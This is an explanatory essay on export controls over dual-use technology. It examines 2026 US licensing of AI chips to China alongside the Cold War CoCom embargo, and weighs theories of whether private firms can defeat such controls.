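# Whether democratic market economies can restrict military-relevant technology when private firms resist

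## How technology controls work and why firms resist them

An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed technology abroad, or to listed buyers, without a government licence. The United States and its allies have used such rules since the late 1940s to keep technology with military uses from rival states. In a market economy, this technology usually belongs to private firms, which design it and sell it mostly to civilian customers. Controls cost these firms sales that would otherwise be legal. Firms often oppose new controls, and they have the money and expertise to do it well. People have disagreed for more than seventy years about whether a democratic government can maintain controls against that opposition, and whether the controls achieve anything if it does.

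In the current case, artificial intelligence chips, the American designers Nvidia and AMD need permission to sell their advanced products to China from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs dual-use export controls. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), a press release of 19 November, applicants asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved a little over 879,000. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) gave the period as December 2025 to May 2026 and named some of the buyers: 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Commerce Department licensed these sales even though all four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged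 Chinese military companies.

### Dual-use technology

Dual-use technology means goods, software or know-how with both civilian and military uses. The same processor can train a shopping assistant or a system that finds targets in drone footage.

*Public Comments of Kevin Wolf, Emily Kilcrease, and Jasper Helder Regarding Areas* (2022) compares the official definitions, which differ. The European Union and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting states that agrees on common control lists, both tie the term to weapons, so an item with no link to making or using weapons cannot qualify. The United States has a similar definition, but since 2013 its official commentary has made clear that it also controls some purely civilian items. The US government therefore has more legal room to impose controls than European governments do.

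A government can aim a control at the item, the buyer or the purpose. Wolf and colleagues call these list-based, end-user and end-use controls, and all three can apply to a single transaction. They also point out that applying for a licence is the ordinary way to comply with the rules, though it is often mistaken for seeking a waiver from them.

### One chip sale, from application to decision

Suppose Nvidia wants to ship its H200, a chip for training and running AI models, to a Chinese internet company with a data centre in China. BIS issued the rules below in January 2026.

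To find out whether it needs a licence to export a chip, Nvidia first checks the Commerce Control List, which catalogues items by technical description. Most American products are not on the list and need no licence for most buyers. Nvidia's H200 chip falls under entry 3A090.a, which covers chips above a performance threshold. The regulations as written require a licence for this class of chip worldwide (Covington, *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced*, 2026).

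The destination then determines how sceptically officials read the application. For advanced chips going to China, they had applied a presumption of denial, refusing unless the applicant gave them a strong reason not to. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for the H200 and weaker chips. The change covers only shipments from the United States to users in China or Macau. If the same Chinese company wants the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia, officials still presume denial. BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year, because firms rarely apply when they expect a refusal. A count of refusals therefore understates what a strict policy blocks.

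Nvidia must also certify that the transaction breaks no rule on forbidden buyers or military uses. Because customers can rent out a chip's computing power remotely, Nvidia must show that the customer screens its own clients and must list remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and five other places. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Some conditions have little to do with the buyer. Exports may not delay any order from an American customer, use up factory capacity that American customers need, or exceed half the number of units sold for use in the United States.

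The application then goes round the government. BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the part of the regulations on licence review, sets these stages:

| Stage | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| First check | BIS | 9 days from registration |
| Recommendations | Defense, State and Energy | 30 days from referral |
| Operating Committee, if they disagree | The committee's chair | 14 days after the deadline for recommendations |
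| Advisory Committee on Export Policy, on appeal | Majority vote | 11 days from the appeal |
| Export Administration Review Board, on further appeal | Majority vote, with the Commerce Secretary in the chair | 11 days from the appeal |
| Final appeal | The President | None given |

BIS must decide a license application or refer it to the President within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for more information or checking on the buyer. A department that sends no recommendation within 30 days is treated as having no objection. A department that objects and gives its legal grounds can take the dispute as far as the President, so the Pentagon can contest a chip sale but cannot veto it.

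If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it must write to Nvidia with its reasons and any changes that would lead it to reconsider. Nvidia has 20 days to respond and can later appeal, so a refusal often opens a negotiation. If BIS approves, the licence covers only the items, parties and uses in the application, and BIS can revoke it without notice. Approval also does not mean that the chips reach a Chinese data centre. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries in the House committee's records are labelled "Approved, not shipped."

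This procedure is designed to be careful, but how carefully staff apply it depends on the people in charge. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

### Rules that reach beyond the shipment

Four further legal terms come up again and again.

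The Entity List is the US list of foreign organisations that may not receive specified American technology without a licence. The standard for listing is fairly loose, since BIS needs only a reasonable belief that an organisation is involved in activities against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides which organisations to add or remove. Under BIS's *Procedures for End-User Review Committee Entity List and 'Military End User' (MEU)*, a majority can add a name but only a unanimous vote can remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list for years.

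The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* covers a foreign item if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if the factory that made it, or a major component of that factory, is such a product. A chip made in Taiwan with American machines can therefore fall under American law even if it never enters the United States. Whether the seller of a covered item needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. According to BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, American goods also stay under American rules after export, so a resale from Singapore to Shanghai can need a licence too.

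US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export. If a Chinese engineer in a California office opens controlled design files, the firm is treated as having exported them to China. For technology firms that recruit worldwide, export controls therefore affect hiring and limit who may attend which meetings.

An is-informed letter lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one named company without a public rule. It works fast and gives buyers no warning in which to stockpile, but it also means that a firm can suddenly need a licence for a product it could export without one the day before.

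### The firms' case

Firms usually argue that a control will hurt them and do little to the rival country. They rarely argue that the rival's army should have their products.

One argument against controls is that they reduce the money firms have for research. Designing an advanced chip costs about the same whether the firm sells one million or two, so a firm that loses a large market has less to spend on the next design, and its lead may shrink. Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023) accept much of this in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*. They write that large civilian markets draw private money into research and lower the price the military pays, and that controls on products sold in those markets can cut profits and slow innovation. The argument is weaker when the product is scarce. If Nvidia can sell every H200 it makes, a lost Chinese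 sale costs it only the difference between what the Chinese buyer and the next buyer would pay. BIS evidently thought scarcity was a real possibility, because its January 2026 rule included protections for American customers.

Another reason firms resist controls is foreign availability, which means that a buyer can get an equivalent product from another country. If only the United States restricts the product, the American firm loses the sale to a foreign competitor and the rival country still gets the technology. Firms therefore tend to prefer controls that all the main supplier countries adopt together. American law partly accounts for this problem. For one set of chip-related controls, BIS uses case-by-case review where a foreign product outside those controls performs the same function. Equivalence is hard to judge, however, because a Chinese chip with half the speed can serve as a substitute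 only for some jobs. The people who know most about the competing product are also usually the ones who want the licence.

Firms also warn that foreign customers will redesign their products to avoid American parts. A manufacturer that fears losing its supply, or fears that one American component will bring its whole product under American law, has a reason to buy elsewhere even while American parts are still available. Firms can therefore lose sales that the controls were never meant to restrict. Gallagher and colleagues found that, since the Cold War, controls have often pushed their targets to develop the restricted technology themselves. It is difficult to establish how much of that work the targets would have done anyway, and firms have every reason to assume they would have done none of it.

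Finally, firms complain that the rules are unclear and unstable. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can change controls without first publishing a draft and inviting comments. The January 2026 rule took effect the day it was published. Ten months later, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again for sales to third-party data centres abroad (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Chips take years to develop, so a firm that designs one to fit just under a threshold may find that the threshold no longer applies by the time the product ships.

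Officials sometimes agree with the firms, so describing controls as a conflict between state and industry is often too simple. When the H200 rule came out, Kessler said in a BIS statement that controlled sales to China would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem," an argument a chip company might also make.

### Theories of who wins

The best-known reason to expect firms to prevail comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Members of a large group benefit whether or not they help, so most leave the work to others. An export control concentrates its costs on a handful of firms and spreads its benefit, a little more safety, across the whole country. Olson's theory therefore predicts that the firms will fight the control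 without facing organised opposition from the public.

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business would get favorable policies even if it never lobbied. Private managers decide where to invest and whom to hire, but voters hold elected officials responsible for the results. Officials have to induce firms to invest because they cannot order them to, so they avoid policies that might discourage investment. The government depends even more on technology firms because it also needs them for military strength. When BIS justified the H200 rule by the security benefits of American leadership in AI, it treated the success of private companies as part of national security. On that view, a control that hurts those companies also does some harm to security.

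Lindblom's argument does not easily explain why business sometimes loses. Pepper Culpepper, another political scientist, tried to explain when it wins and when it loses in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of company takeover rules in Europe and Japan. His explanation was salience, or how much attention the public and the press pay to an issue. When salience is low, politicians defer to managers, who know the subject and have staff to work on it. When it is high, politicians worry more about voters, and managers' expertise counts for less. Export controls seem ideal for quiet politics. They involve technical entries such as 3A090.a, and Wolf and colleagues remarked that until recently hardly anyone outside a small circle of specialists discussed them. But Culpepper's theory may need adjusting here, because the security services also work out of public view. A rule issued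 suddenly and without public comment favours whoever was involved in drafting it, which may well have been the Pentagon.

Michael Mastanduno's work on the Cold War suggests that firms are less able to block controls than scholars usually assumed. The prevailing view was that the American state was strong abroad but weak at home, where private interests could gain influence within it and block its policies. *Trade as a strategic weapon* (Mastanduno 1988) tested that view on early postwar controls on trade with the Soviet bloc, defining the state as the president and the president's main foreign policy advisers. It found that winning the support of allied governments was by far the hardest task those officials faced. *Economic Containment* later examined how the allies cooperated through CoCom, the body that coordinated the Western embargo. If Mastanduno is right, an American executive with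 clear goals can impose costs on its own firms, and its main problem is foreign competitors that supply the restricted goods instead. The early postwar executive had the advantage, however, that State, Commerce and Defense agreed on the basic strategy. It is much less clear what happens when the departments disagree or the president sides with the exporter.

These accounts can all be partly true, but they predict different outcomes. If firms keep winning when an issue gets wide public attention as well as when it gets little, that favours Lindblom over Culpepper. If the outcome follows the president's own view regardless of public attention, that favours Mastanduno.

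### An invented example

These invented numbers show the arithmetic behind Olson's argument. Suppose a new control costs one firm 5 billion dollars in sales. At a 50 percent margin, the firm would lose 2.5 billion dollars in profit. The control would also provide 10 billion dollars' worth of security, spread evenly over 330 million people, or about 30 dollars each. The country would gain four times what the firm loses, so on these figures the government should impose the control.

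If a lobbying campaign cuts the chance of the control by one percentage point, the firm should be willing to pay up to 25 million dollars for it. If a citizen's letter to Congress raises the chance by one in a million, a generous estimate, the letter is worth three thousandths of a cent to that citizen. Both therefore act sensibly when the firm hires lobbyists and the citizen does nothing.

The main thing the example leaves out is that defence ministries and legislators are organised too. The citizen with 30 dollars at stake does not have to write a letter, because the Department of Defense employs people to read licence applications and object to them. Members of Congress build careers on the issue. In remarks that appear in the Ripon Society's *Saying America is in an AI Arms Race* (2026), Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Congress had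 no business telling chip companies where to sell, but he made an exception for AI chips because of their military importance. The committee backed his bill on chip licences by 42 votes to 2 despite White House opposition, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

Legislators can also obtain licensing information, which the 2018 act requires the Commerce Department to provide when the chair or senior minority member of the relevant committee asks for it. The Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under* describes two Democrats using that power over chip sales to China, and Mast relied on the same act to publish the November records. Publication raises salience, which on Culpepper's account reduces the firms' advantage.

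The example also omits companies that gain from a control, such as an American cloud provider that is waiting for chips and benefits when fewer go to China. It also leaves out that citizens bear part of the firm's loss, as shareholders or employees. The 10 billion dollars is the least certain figure in the calculation. An accountant can work out lost sales, but nobody can say with much confidence what a delay in a rival's weapons programme is worth. If the rival can buy an equal chip elsewhere, the security benefit falls towards zero and the firm still loses its 2.5 billion dollars.

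### The claim about state-led economies, and four tests

Governments in state-led economies, where the state owns or can direct the main firms, may find it easier than democracies to restrict exports, as observers often conclude. The Soviet Union had such an economy, and China does to a lesser degree. These governments can order an enterprise not to sell and replace a manager who is slow to comply, and they face no hostile lobbying campaign or opposition party releasing their licence files. But state ownership does not remove a manager's interest in a profitable sale, and a government that runs the firms also bears their losses directly.

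A country's ability to keep its technology from leaving is also separate from its ability to use foreign technology. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) notes that the Soviet Union got around the Western embargo through smuggling, espionage and shipments via third countries, but still fell behind because its economy could not absorb or spread what it obtained. Chinese firms, by contrast, are both obtaining banned technology and building on it. Tight state control of enterprises may have helped the Soviet Union keep secrets, but it evidently did not help the country use foreign technology.

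To compare cases this different, it helps to ask four things about each control.

- Is it adopted? A government may drop a proposal, or water it down until the firms no longer mind.
- Does it last? The presumption of denial on the H200 was real policy, and a later administration removed it.
- Is it enforced? A rule needs inspectors, penalties and honest paperwork. The House Foreign Affairs Committee alleged that some of Nvidia's requests relied on possible fronts for chip smuggling, which is the kind of thing a reviewer has to catch.
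- Does it deny the rival anything that matters? A control can pass the other tests and still fail here, because the rival buys elsewhere, makes its own or never needed the item.

Denial is the hardest test to apply because it requires comparing what the rival has with what it would have had without the control. Gallagher and colleagues concluded that post-Cold War attempts to deny dual-use technology to determined states slowed those states but rarely stopped them. They thought denial was more feasible for hardware that depends on a few scarce parts or materials, and likely to fail for technology that is almost entirely software. If a control can usually achieve no more than delay, its value depends on how long the delay lasts and what the government and its firms do with the time.

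## The Cold War embargo, 1949 to 1991

The longest attempt to achieve such a delay began in 1949. Congress passed the Export Control Act that year, and the United States and its allies founded CoCom to coordinate an embargo on the Soviet bloc. CoCom's members eventually included Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. Conditions were good for an embargo, since the bloc accounted for at most a tenth of the members' trade and most members had joined military alliances against it. The members still argued about the embargo for four decades.

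### How CoCom worked

CoCom delegates met in Paris to negotiate lists of goods, such as computers, telephone systems and metalworking machines, that no member would sell to the bloc without the others' consent. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno explain that CoCom never became a treaty because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. It also helped that CoCom did not publish its lists or debates, although member governments issued their own control lists.

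CoCom's decisions required unanimity. A single government could keep an item off the list, so the United States could not outvote its allies to impose a new control. A single government could also keep a listed item on the list or block another member's sale of it. CoCom had no inspectors or courts. Each member applied the rules through its own export laws, according to Tarlowe's *Deregulating Dual-Use Exports to Russia*, so each government decided how strictly to enforce them.

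A government could ask for an exception by showing that a listed item had lost its military importance or that the buyer was unlikely to put it to military use. During détente, the easing of East-West tension in the 1970s, exceptions rose to thousands a year, many of them requested by the United States. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped them improve the guidance of their ballistic missiles. As American requests grew, other members also asked for more, and some ignored CoCom.

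American exporters did well in those years largely because the president also wanted the trade. They had much less influence when the president changed course. Carter and Reagan both used export controls to punish Soviet conduct, including the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Exporters complained that this "light switch" diplomacy made it hard to sign contracts, but their complaints did not stop it. This fits Mastanduno's view that a determined American executive branch can impose costs on its own country's firms.

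European firms had better protection because their governments took their side. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Reagan imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union and applied them to foreign companies too. Western European firms were then working on a pipeline with the Soviets. Margaret Thatcher, usually a close ally, said of the American policy, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their firms to ignore the American rules and fulfil their contracts. Lind and Mastanduno report that the embargo had almost no effect on the Soviet Union.

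### From products to know-how

By the mid-1970s, many people in the Pentagon thought the controls restricted the wrong things. An advisory panel under J. Fred Bucy, an executive vice president of the chipmaker Texas Instruments, proposed an alternative in the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy Report. Industry had a large part in writing it. Gordon Moore of Intel sat on one subcommittee, and executives from Boeing, Lockheed and Hewlett-Packard sat on others.

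Bucy's panel argued that a country gains far more from learning how to design and make a product than from buying one. A buyer who learns to run a chip factory can make more chips, improve them and apply the same skills elsewhere, and the seller can never take that knowledge back. The panel also believed that engineers could rarely work out current manufacturing methods by taking a product apart.

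It ranked 17 ways of transferring technology. Turnkey factories, which a seller builds and hands over ready to run, came at the top, along with licences that included extensive teaching. Ordinary product sales came near the bottom, with sales literature and trade exhibits. The panel therefore wanted the government to concentrate on three kinds of export:

- detailed design and manufacturing information, especially with teaching;
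- "keystone" equipment, meaning the one special machine that completes a production line;
- products that come with extensive instruction in operating or maintaining them.

The panel thought the strictness of a control should depend on the kind of lead it protected. If both countries were making small improvements along the same path, the gap would narrow anyway, and a control could only slow the process. If the United States had made a conceptual leap, the government should withhold every key element of it. The panel put little trust in promises about end use, partly because it expected sellers to be reluctant to report their own customers.

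Under the panel's proposals, the government would watch factories, training and technical data much more closely, and in return exporters would see most product controls dropped and the CoCom list drastically shortened. The panel complained that licensing officials were giving routine sales as much attention as dangerous ones.

The government adopted the new controls without giving up many of the old ones. Congress wrote the idea into the Export Administration Act of 1979, and the Pentagon drew up a Militarily Critical Technologies List. *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, part of a 1987 National Academies study by a panel of scientists and executives, described the list as a classified document of 800 pages. It set no priorities, and its compilers had not considered whether the Soviets could get the same technology elsewhere. American officials also pressed their allies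 to adopt the approach. In January 1982 CoCom held its first ministerial meeting in 25 years, and the National Academies credited the Defense and State Departments with shifting CoCom's list reviews from products to technology.

Bucy's principle widened the lists because know-how is harder than products to divide into civilian and military. Officials can ask whether an army or a farm is buying a truck, but the methods for making a good engine or a memory chip have both civilian and military uses, and experts could not agree on which methods were "critical" or "revolutionary." Bucy's panel remarked that even commercial computers would give the Soviets useful experience in managing complex systems, reasoning that could justify controlling almost any computer.

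Politics also made it risky to remove items from the control list. When Soviet units entered Afghanistan in trucks from the Kama River plant, which used Western equipment, members of Congress asked who had approved the sale of that equipment. Officials did not want to face the same question about another item. In the 1980s the Pentagon still insisted on controls for personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

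Firms had a legal remedy. In 1979 and again in 1985, Congress told the Commerce Department to identify controlled goods that the Soviets could make themselves or buy freely elsewhere. Its office completed 20 assessments of existing controls, but most were then held up in review between departments, some for up to eight months. The National Academies panel found that the Pentagon was using the review to cause delay. Only three published findings, on silicon-wafer saws, one type of sensor and floppy disks, favoured the exporters. By 1985 about 40 percent of American manufactured exports needed some kind of specific licence, and the United States alone controlled 27 categories of goods not on the CoCom list.

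### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known breach of the embargo began when French companies sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines, which cut metal into complex shapes. France later played down a sale of this kind, saying that the machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits, that détente had been in fashion and that CoCom did not work very well anyway. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, had turned away Soviet buyers before, but according to Lind and Mastanduno, it reconsidered when it learned of the French sales.

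In the early 1980s a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB bought advanced milling machines that could cut smoother submarine propellers, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*. Smoother propellers make less noise, so submarines are harder to find. Toshiba Machine supplied the machines, which went to a shipyard in Leningrad, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computerised equipment to control them. The sale was part of a much larger trade. Norwegian police found that a Kongsberg subsidiary had sold the Soviets 140 computerised milling devices through other countries between 1974 and 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*.

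The affair became public in 1987. Several members of Congress invited the press to watch them smash a Toshiba radio with a sledgehammer, and others drafted bills to punish both companies. The White House was less enthusiastic about the bills. In a September 1987 statement, it called the sale a serious blow to collective security but argued that the problem went well beyond these two firms (Reagan Library, 1987). The scandal nonetheless helped to produce American sanctions against Toshiba. Japan's trade ministry could already restrict exports for economic reasons, and according to the National Academies, legal amendments in 1987 added international security as a ground.

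A Japanese court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives. By then it had become less certain that the sale had made Soviet propellers quieter. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that American authorities had contradicted one another on whether the propellers became quieter before or after the sale. If they became quieter before it, the machines cannot have caused the first improvement, though they may have helped the Soviets make more or better propellers.

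The failure of enforcement is much clearer. Toshiba Machine broke the rules partly because it believed that competitors were already breaking them, so poor enforcement in one country weakened compliance in another. Public ownership did not prevent violations either, since the Norwegian state owned Kongsberg. The Toshiba deal was also not the last of its kind. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probing Illegal Exports to Soviet Union* described an American investigation into suspected illegal equipment sales that had continued until at least 1986. The firms that Norwegian police had named included the French machine-tool maker Forest Line.

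### What the controls cost

Toshiba gave Congress a reason to tighten controls in the same year that the National Academies gave it reasons to loosen them. The Multinational Monitor (1987) described these as the two key events shaping export policy that year. The Academies' most quoted number was an estimate that the control system had cost the American economy 9.3 billion dollars in 1985. A consulting firm, Quick, Finan & Associates, calculated it for the panel from these parts:

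| Loss | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Sales to other Western countries | 5.9 |
| Sales to the Soviet bloc | 1.4 |
| Administrative costs to firms | 0.5 |
| Reduced research and development | 0.5 |
| Value of refused licences | 0.5 |
| Profits on foreign affiliates' sales | 0.5 |

The consultants compared the existing rules with an imaginary system in which every CoCom country applied the same controls. Their figure measures what it cost the United States to be stricter than its allies and leaves out most of the cost of the embargo itself. This is also why lost sales to friendly countries make up almost two thirds of the total, since a West German factory that wanted to avoid American paperwork could buy from a Japanese supplier. The consultants also estimated that nearly 200,000 jobs were lost.

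The panel published the estimate as a rough guide and did not base its recommendations on it, because the estimate did not reflect whether the controls worked. The data were also poor. Companies seldom know exactly why a customer chose another supplier, and exporters have a motive to blame the government. In the panel's survey of 170 firms, 52 percent said they had lost sales mainly because of controls.

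A change in the rules for scientific instruments provided firmer evidence. In April 1984 the Commerce Department freed about half the categories of analytic instruments from licensing, and eight months later it reimposed many of the controls. After adjusting for exchange rates, prices and foreign demand, the panel's analysts found that exports rose about 7 percent above the expected level while the rules were loose, then fell 12 percent below it after they tightened. Although this was only one industry over a short period, its exporters lost sales soon after the controls returned.

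Critics attacked the 9.3 billion dollar figure from opposite directions. The economics journalist Robert Kuttner argued in *Industrial Policy in Reverse* that the cumulative cost was far higher, because the controls fell hardest on the newest products, where American firms had their greatest advantage, and because customers remembered delays when they placed later orders. Richard Perle, who had run export control policy at the Pentagon under Reagan, rejected the whole argument. He told the Multinational Monitor that competitiveness was "this year's slogan masquerading as a policy" and that commercial greed was threatening six years of work.

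In a 1985 Pentagon study of the benefits of the controls, military and technical experts examined 79 important licence applications, mostly refused, for direct sales to the bloc. They estimated that approving them would have forced the United States and NATO to spend an extra 7.3 to 14.6 billion dollars over 13 years. They assumed that a refused licence meant the Soviets went without the technology, and did not check whether Moscow could get it elsewhere or use it. The National Academies panel asked for the supporting data and never received it. Spread over 13 years, the estimated saving is roughly a tenth of the consultants' estimate of the annual cost, but the two figures are not comparable because the saving covers only 79 sales to the bloc, while the cost covers the entire licensing system.

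The panel's stronger criticism was that officials misdirected their effort. About 90 percent of licence applications were for exports to non-communist countries, and many of those were for ordinary goods. One American customs officer abroad told the panel, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs." Small firms' applications took 25 percent longer than those of large exporters, and officials were two and a half times as likely to refuse them.

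Firms got substantial relief only in June 1990, when the Bush administration agreed to a shorter list of highly sensitive products and loosened controls on computers, telecommunications and machine tools. Kuttner attributed the decision to pressure from allies, Congress and industry, and to the end of the Cold War. Firms had been making much the same case for years, so the fading Soviet threat was probably the deciding factor. CoCom itself lasted until 1994.

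### What Moscow obtained

The Soviet Union organised its search for Western technology centrally. Weapons designers requested specific machines or documents, and the Military Industrial Commission turned their requests into lists with budgets, which it assigned to the KGB, military intelligence, the trade ministry and scientific bodies. Western governments learned the details from papers that a Soviet insider, code-named Farewell, gave to French intelligence. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) is based partly on these papers and gives examples of what the programme achieved. Soviet officials calculated that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved them five years in developing radar. Soviet engineers copied an Intel microprocessor so closely that they included its American part number in their own.

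In 1982 John McMahon, deputy director of the CIA, told a meeting of government and industry that Soviet intelligence operations had supplied about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviets held. He did not say how the figure was calculated. Other official figures were similar but measured different things. The U.S. Department of Defense credited Soviet and East European intelligence with 60 to 70 percent of everything the commission's programme collected and about 90 percent of the items Moscow valued most. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* attributed about 70 percent of the most significant military items to the two main Soviet services.

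McMahon's percentages include material that intelligence officers gathered openly, so they do not mean that spies stole three quarters of the technology. About 90 percent of the documents that the Soviets collected each year were unclassified. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) reported that Soviet officials turned to covert methods when they could not buy what they needed legally. A high share for the spies therefore does not mean that export controls had no effect, and it may show that controls were blocking ordinary purchases.

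Other evidence suggests that the controls delayed the Soviets and raised their costs. Intelligence sources told the National Academies panel that the Soviets paid at least twice the market price for technology they obtained illegally. The Soviets also met only about a third of their requirements in any year. However, 70 percent of the targeted items they obtained were under some form of export control. That proportion was the same in the early 1980s as in the late 1970s, when Western controls were looser.

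The most alarming estimate, in a 1985 Pentagon paper, was that the Western lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to four to six years. The Pentagon attributed most of the decline to manufacturing equipment that the Soviets had acquired. Lind and Mastanduno describe the lead as American, but the original wording includes Japan and other Western countries. The CIA may have drafted the paper. In *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, Gates, a senior CIA official, hinted that his correspondent would recognise the paper's style.

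The published paper does not explain how the lead was calculated, and other officials reached quite different numbers. In 1978, Maurice Mountain, who directed export control policy at the Pentagon, put the American lead in electronics at two to five years. An American intelligence estimate in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* placed Soviet military technology about five years behind overall and as much as 15 years behind in parts of computing. The size of the lead also depends on what is compared, since a laboratory can copy one chip long before a factory can produce a million reliable ones. The Soviets probably narrowed the gap, since they had obtained more than 2,500 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, but the evidence does not support a figure as precise as "six years".

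Soviet successes also weakened part of Bucy's argument. His panel had thought that buyers could learn little from products without instruction. Nine years later, the U.S. Department of Defense concluded that the Soviets gained lasting value from equipment sold without know-how, because they copied designs and put Western machines directly into their production lines. It recommended protecting dual-use products as carefully as the knowledge behind them, which made the shorter control list that Bucy wanted even less likely.

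### Why the Soviet economy could not use it

The Soviet Union offers little support for the idea that state-led economies control technology more easily. No private firm could lobby against Moscow, sue it or move production abroad, and the government had little trouble preventing enterprises from selling military technology to the West. But this restriction was easy to enforce because few foreigners wanted the technology. Bucy's subcommittees looked for Soviet-bloc technology worth trading for in their four industries, which included jet engines and semiconductors, and found none. Where the Soviets did have secrets the West wanted, state control was not enough to keep them, as the Farewell papers showed.

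The Soviet government was much less successful at getting enterprises to use Western technology than at obtaining it. Central planners judged factory managers by output, and installing a new process put the quota at risk because it meant stopping production, retraining workers and finding unfamiliar parts. A Western manager who took that risk could win customers, but a Soviet manager had no competitors and gained little from success. Soviet managers could not openly oppose the state's technology policy, but they were often slow to adopt anything new.

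The economist Philip Hanson, whose work Lind and Mastanduno draw on, found that Soviet imports of Western chemical plants led to continuing dependence on foreign suppliers. An embargo cannot explain this dependence, because the Soviets bought the plants openly. In one case, plant managers refused instructions that said only to open a valve, and made the British exporter specify "using both hands, three times counterclockwise." Managers who needed such detailed instructions were unlikely to improve on the design.

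Copying also kept Soviet electronics behind, because by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a Western factory, Western firms had moved on to the next generation. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology*, subtitled "Little Prospect for Catching Up", forecast that the Soviets would not have a supercomputer before 1985, nine years after an American company had delivered one commercially. Pentagon analysts blamed the lag on weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy and excessive secrecy. Secrecy helped keep technology from foreigners, but it also kept engineers in one ministry from learning what those in another had done.

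The Soviet military sector made better use of Western technology than the civilian economy did. It had first claim on money, equipment and talented engineers, and the Pentagon counted more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year that benefited from Western technology. Many of those benefits may have been small, and the Soviet managers who reported them had reason to exaggerate. Still, a government can give a stolen radar design to one weapons bureau without spreading it through the whole economy. Central planning was therefore a smaller handicap for individual weapons than for computing or machine tools, where progress depended on thousands of suppliers.

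### Did the embargo help to win the Cold War?

Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet Union's own economy held it back more than CoCom did. If CoCom's aim was to prevent the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal, they write, it plainly failed. They accept that CoCom may have helped the West keep its technological lead, but find its effect hard to separate from the effects of Soviet inefficiency and Western innovation. They say CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its list was short, but enforcement suffered later as Soviet theft and requests for exceptions increased.

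Supporters of the embargo give it more credit, and some say it helped to win the Cold War. They point out that the Soviet Union paid inflated prices, supported a large spying operation and waited for equipment, while the West moved towards weapons that relied on advanced electronics. In 1988 the Pentagon still saw a sizable American advantage in microelectronics and data processing and planned its new weapons around it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says*. The Soviets' dependence on stolen technology also made them vulnerable. Once Farewell had revealed what they were looking for, the United States could sometimes supply them with sabotaged equipment and faulty designs.

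Hanson supports a modest version of this view. He judged that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development because it delayed progress. This is compatible with his findings on the chemical industry, since having to smuggle machines can further delay an economy that is already slow to adopt technology.

The claim that the embargo decided the outcome of the Cold War depends on what the Soviets would have done with free access to Western chipmaking equipment. They might have built better missiles and submarines sooner, given how well the military sector used what it stole. They seem less likely to have built a competitive computer industry, because the chemical plants they bought legally did not give them a competitive chemical industry. The evidence supports only the smaller claim that the embargo delayed Soviet military electronics by some years.

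## Encryption, computers and satellites in the 1990s

CoCom closed in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996. Its 33 original members included Russia and other former targets of the embargo. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, the cryptography experts Diffie and Landau (2000) explain that each member reviews its own exports under "national discretion." The United States had lost its CoCom veto, so it could only ask France not to sell listed machine tools.

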